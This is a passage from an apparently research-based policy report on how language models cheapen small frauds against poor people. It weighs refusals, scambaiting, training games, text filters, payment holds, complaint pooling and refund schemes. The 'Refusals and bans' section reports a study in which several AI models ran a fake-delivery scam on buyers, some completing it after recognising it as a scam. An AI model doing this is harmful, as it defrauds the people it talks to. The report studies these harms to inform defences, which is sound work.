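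The EU's payment rules have no results to judge yet. Member states adopted them by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (Portugal Brief, 2026) gives 14 December as the date of Parliament's final vote.

### Refusals and bans

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with fraud, and they ban accounts they catch. *I Do Intend to Deliver* shows that models differ widely in how often they refuse. When asked to run the fake delivery scam, Grok refused in all 120 chats, usually in its first message. Five of the other nine models neither refused nor warned the buyer in any chat. Muse warned the buyer in 55 of its 120 chats, and the remaining three each stopped in 13 or fewer.

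Counting only refusals misses some of the protection. Opus refused or warned the buyer in only 7 chats, but in 88 others it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, and it took the money in just 25. This could hurt a scammer more than a refusal would, because he pays for a whole conversation and may not notice why it earned nothing. Sonnet and GPT also agreed to payment on delivery, but almost only with the most guarded buyers. Recognising a possible scam didn't always stop the models from completing it. In 133 of the chats that ended in payment, the model had identified one in its reasoning or messages.

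A scammer needs only one model that complies, though, and six of the ten had open weights, so anyone can download them and run them outside a company's control. Buyers paid in 76% of the chats with those six and 40% of the chats with the four closed models. If refusals and bans only pushed scammers to a model that cost twice as much, L* would rise from $86 to $93. To return L* to the human worker's $959, safeguards would have to cover every capable model, including those that people have already downloaded.

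Refusals can also affect honest people. Squire gave the models a plain request to sell furniture and collect a delivery fee, and a small trader who takes deposits might write something similar. Opus's compromise would still let that trader make a sale, while Grok's refusal would not.

### Why wasting a scammer's time works less well against AI

Scambaiters pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time and learn where they collect money. LLMs can now do much of this work. In the deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied, conversations in which the scammer replied averaged 13 messages and more than 10 days, and the longest had 206 messages. The work still took human time because a person approved every message before it went out.

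Wasting scammers' time works well when human workers handle the replies. Suppose there is one fake victim for every real person who replies. In the base case, this doubles the labour per victim and raises the worker's L* from $959 to about $1,840. A scammer whose LLM costs five cents per reply spends only another five cents for each real reply, so L* rises from $86 to $93. Defenders would need about 12 fake victims per real one to double the LLM scammer's L*.

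Baiting can do more by exposing the accounts fraudsters use. Suppose there is only one fake victim for every ten real people who reply, and each fake victim obtains an account number 32% of the time, as in that deployment. If the bank closes each account and a replacement costs $20, the text fraud's L* rises to $178. This is the best case for the defenders, because many fake victims would get the same account number, which a bank can close only once, and some banks would be slow.

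Scammers can respond by testing people before giving them account details. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, model this as a game in which the scammer reassesses after every message whether the other party is real. A scammer who drops a real victim loses one payment, but one who trusts a fake victim can lose an account. In their model, scamming becomes unprofitable once fake victims are common enough, and defenders gain more than scammers when both improve at the same pace.

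Those results come from simulations with one set of baseline values, drawn partly from the deployment above, where the scammers were people. An automated scammer can ask many more questions at little extra cost before it reveals anything. This screening may still help some real people, since a scammer who fears baiters will drop anyone who hesitates or seems odd.

### Practice, warnings and message filters

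Most providers try to protect customers by warning them, but trials of such warnings have been discouraging. *Can providing information to consumers about scams mitigate victimization?*, an Innovations for Poverty Action study in Kenya, concluded that untargeted information campaigns may not be worth their cost. In the study's online survey, women and people who seldom used digital finance were worse at telling scams from genuine messages, so the people who most needed help were probably also the hardest to reach. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024), which examined a Danish bank's mass message to customers over 40, notes that there is little evidence that such campaigns work.

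Fraud training could even increase losses if it makes people trust a service more without helping them spot scams. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Evaluating Digital Fraud Prevention Methods for Small Businesses in Nigeria* reports that fraud training for small traders raised their trust in digital payments by 7–10% and taught them more about fraud, but neither the training nor a system for verifying messages made them better at recognising scams.

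The strongest positive result comes from a randomised trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda, reported in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026). The training was an audio game about a couple who run a small business, and it was free to play on any basic phone. Players practise responding to a caller who wants a PIN, someone posing as the mobile money provider, and a prize that is too good to be true. They press keys to choose a response, then hear what happens. The game teaches them to stop, check through a channel they trust, and refuse or report.

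Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. Text message reminders had no effect on people who hadn't played. If the whole reduction came from fewer people paying, it would raise L* from $86 to $105 in the text fraud and from $14 to $16 in the mobile money call. Scammers would still profit from the typical theft, so the training protects the people who played but not their neighbours.

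The training is cheap, though. Bird and Mazer estimate that giving it to Uganda's mobile money users would prevent at least 160,000 frauds a year, at a cost of about $789,000 if the phone companies charge commercial rates and $30,000 if they carry the calls free. That is between 19 cents and $5 per fraud prevented. However, they helped create the game they tested, and the reduction in losses appeared among people who had recently encountered a scam, a smaller group than the estimate implies. The game also covers only short frauds, and it is not known whether people would keep stopping to check after a scammer had sent them affectionate messages for two months.

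Software could check text messages for scams. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scam Messages in Ghana*, Salifu and Nantogmah (2026) collected 220 text messages from Ghanaian users, 140 of them scams, and trained three simple programs to identify the scams. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a program on messages it didn't learn from, the programs classified 92% to 97% of messages correctly. Two of them made no mistakes on a separate set of 44 messages. Programs this simple could run on a cheap phone or inside the phone company's network.

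Salifu and Nantogmah warn that a small collection of formulaic messages makes scam detection look easier than it is. False warnings are also a problem when scams are a small share of messages. Suppose one message in 100 on a real network is a scam and the best program has the same error rate on scam and genuine messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag nearly all 10 scams and about 34 genuine ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. Customers who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore them, and a filter that blocked the flagged messages would stop some genuine payment confirmations from arriving.

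LLMs make scam messages harder to filter because they can reword them endlessly. Salifu and Nantogmah cite earlier work in which simple filters did well on ordinary scam messages but were easy to evade by changing the wording. They also cite a Namibian study in which accuracy was above 96% in the local language but dropped sharply on messages machine-translated into English. Text filters have to be trained separately for each language, and they don't stop phone calls.

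### Holding the money

The best evidence on stopping payments comes from the United Kingdom. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money, with the victim's firm and the receiving firm splitting the cost equally. Previously, firms paid little for hosting mule accounts. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator that wrote the rule, found that the monthly value of such scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year.

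The pattern across firms suggests that the rule caused part of the fall. The five firms that had received the most stolen money for their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. One firm that had not faced such liability before began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely, and lost about half as much as it had forecast. However, firms with unusually high rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and there is no comparison group because every firm came under the rule at once.

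Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. Losses on payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million to £60 million between 2023 and 2025, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The number of scam payments also rose again in 2025, mainly in low-value scams. If the whole 21% fall came from stopped payments, the text fraud's L* would rise from $86 to about $108, and many small thefts would still be profitable.

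Mobile money providers could use the same idea on the wallets that receive stolen money. A fraudster who automates calls needs wallets that can take more than 100 payments a day from strangers, which few ordinary customers receive. The provider could hold withdrawals from such a wallet until someone has reviewed it. If a wallet that cost the fraudster $20 collected only two payments before the hold, the cost per victim would rise by $10 and L* for the foreign call would reach about $28. A hold also avoids the problem Kenyan traders had with customers who took goods and then reversed the payment, because the money stays in the wallet until the review.

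A market trader also receives many small payments from strangers, so a hold would tie up money she needs for stock. Providers could reduce this problem by exempting wallets with a long history, but then fraudsters would pay more for old wallets, perhaps renting them from poor people who don't know what they will be used for.

Local agents could question customers who try to withdraw money soon after it arrives. Agents know their regular customers better than software does, but they lose the commission if they refuse a withdrawal, and some may be taking a share of the stolen money. No trial seems to have tested whether agents can tell a money mule from a legitimate customer who needs cash quickly.

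### Adding up small complaints

Police have little reason to pursue a single $20 theft, but a thousand such thefts make a $20,000 case. A regulator can find these cases if it groups complaints by the phone number or wallet that received the money. Brazil's police might have started investigating the deepfake advertising group sooner if more of its victims had complained.

Poor victims need a reason to report fraud, and a typical Ugandan victim who pays to seek redress can expect to gain almost nothing. By contrast, from January 2027, a customer in India who reports a small fraud to both the bank and the national cybercrime portal within five days can get back 85% of the loss, according to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026). On those terms, the Ugandan victim would gain about $14 after expenses, and the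 police would have the report in one place.

Bird and Mazer also found that trained users who got reminders complained to the regulator more often. They report a 67% increase, although their detailed figures (0.36 percentage points on a base of 0.7%) imply about 50%. They expect 114,000 extra complaints a year across Uganda, but stress that these are useful only if the regulator acts on them.

Pooling is most promising against local callers, whom the police can reach. If pooling raised the penalty cost of the foreign call from $5 to $20 per victim, L* would rise to about $36, the largest increase for that fraud in this section. Ugandan police can't realistically arrest people in a Cambodian compound, so most of that cost would have to come from frozen wallets. Some of those wallets will belong to poor job seekers who thought they were processing payments.

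### Who gets a refund

A refund reduces the harm to the victim but takes nothing from the scammer. It raises L* only if it gives payment firms a reason to stop the theft. Poor people can miss out on both benefits.

Under the British scheme, firms returned 88% of the total money in eligible claims in the first 18 months, or £316 million (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). But they may keep up to £100 (about $135) of each claim. Frontier Economics found that firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary refund code applied this deduction in 93% of cases, while firms that had joined applied it in 53%. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that the most common cases are purchase scams under £200.

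With the full £100 deduction, someone who loses £80 gets nothing and someone who loses £10,000 gets 99% back. The median low-income victim in the earlier British survey, who lost £299.50, would get two-thirds back. The headline rate of 88% doesn't show this difference because it is a share of the money lost, not of claims. The average eligible claim is about £1,200, so firms could refuse every claim under £100 and barely change that rate.

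The deduction also leaves a gap in firms' incentive to prevent fraud. At the base values, an LLM makes thefts as small as $86 profitable, but a firm that applies the full deduction reimburses nothing on thefts up to $135. Anyone who loses an amount in between has only themselves to rely on. The rise in low-value scams during 2025 is consistent with scammers moving into this gap, but Frontier Economics suggests scammers may instead be splitting one theft into several payments.

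Firms can't apply the deduction to customers they consider vulnerable, which should protect many poor victims. But the share of claims in which firms identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2% to 38%, so a victim's refund may depend on which bank they use. Also, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025.

India's compensation rule favours small losses. It covers losses up to 50,000 rupees, a little over $500, and pays 85% of the loss, up to 25,000 rupees, with no minimum. TaxGuru (2026) quotes the central bank's governor as saying nearly 65% of digital frauds are below 50,000 rupees. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions* (2026) lists rural, cooperative and payments banks, which serve many poorer customers, among those that must comply.

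The Indian rule has other gaps. A customer can claim only once in a lifetime, and the scheme covers only frauds in its first year. Victims have five days to report, which is too short for romance or investment frauds that take weeks to come to light. Economic Laws Practice describes the rule as covering payments that customers make under coercion, intimidation or duress, which may not include a woman who willingly pays a fee for a job that doesn't exist. The central bank also pays most of the compensation for smaller losses, so Indian commercial banks have less reason than British ones to prevent those losses.

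The EU's new refund covers even fewer kinds of fraud. Customers get back the full amount if someone posing as their payment provider deceived them and they report the fraud to the police. The refund does not cover fake jobs, fake romances or fake deliveries. None of these rules helps mobile money customers in Kenya, where a thief can block a reversal by refusing to consent to it.

British data give little support to payment firms' objection that refunds make customers careless. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and FF News reports that refunded victims said they felt more vigilant. The data are a weak test, though, because most customers didn't know about the policy and so had no reason to change their behaviour.

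### Whether friction drives poor people away

Every extra check makes an honest payment slower or less certain, and poor customers may respond by going back to cash. The previous section's measure of harm gives a rough limit on how many customers a check can drive away before it does more harm than good. In Uganda, nine users in 100 lose money in a year. If each loses $20 from a budget of $100 a month, the total harm per 100 users is about 2.0, and a check that halves the losses prevents 1.0. If giving up mobile money costs a customer 2% of their spending, the harm to that customer over a year is 0.24. The limit is therefore about four customers in 100.

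If no customers leave but all are slightly worse off, the limit is about 8 cents per customer per month, less than a typical Ugandan household earns in ten minutes. Using the mean loss of about $62 and spreading it over a year roughly triples both limits, but the burden of delaying every transfer could still easily exceed them.

The evidence from Britain is only partly reassuring. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that people had used bank transfers less since the refund rule, and firms aimed most of the extra checks at risky payments, suspected mules and customers who might be vulnerable. But Britons will mostly put up with annoying bank transfers, whereas a Ugandan trader can switch to cash the same day. Figures for total payments can hide problems among the poorest customers, who make few payments. The checks also cost British firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year,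 and a mobile money provider might pass such costs on in its fees.

The Ugandan game had the opposite effect from the one the objection predicts. Trained users were 2.9 percentage points more likely to save through mobile money and 5.3 points more likely to say that it felt safer. Innovations for Poverty Action's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud* reports that women's use of mobile loans also rose, from 21.2% to 24.1%. Losses fell even though larger balances and more credit give a thief more to take. The game takes 18 minutes on average, worth about 17 cents at the median household's income, and saves the average user about 40 cents a year in expected losses.

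Holds on payments are harder to justify, and whether they are worthwhile depends on their design. Checking only large payments spares poor customers the delay but, like the British deduction, leaves small thefts alone. Checking every small payment would breach the 8-cent limit. A hold triggered by the receiving wallet's behavior avoids both problems, because most customers never notice it and it catches a $20 theft as readily as a $2,000 one. However, it burdens traders whose wallets look like a money mule's. A provider could try it in a few districts first and count how many of those traders stop accepting mobile money.
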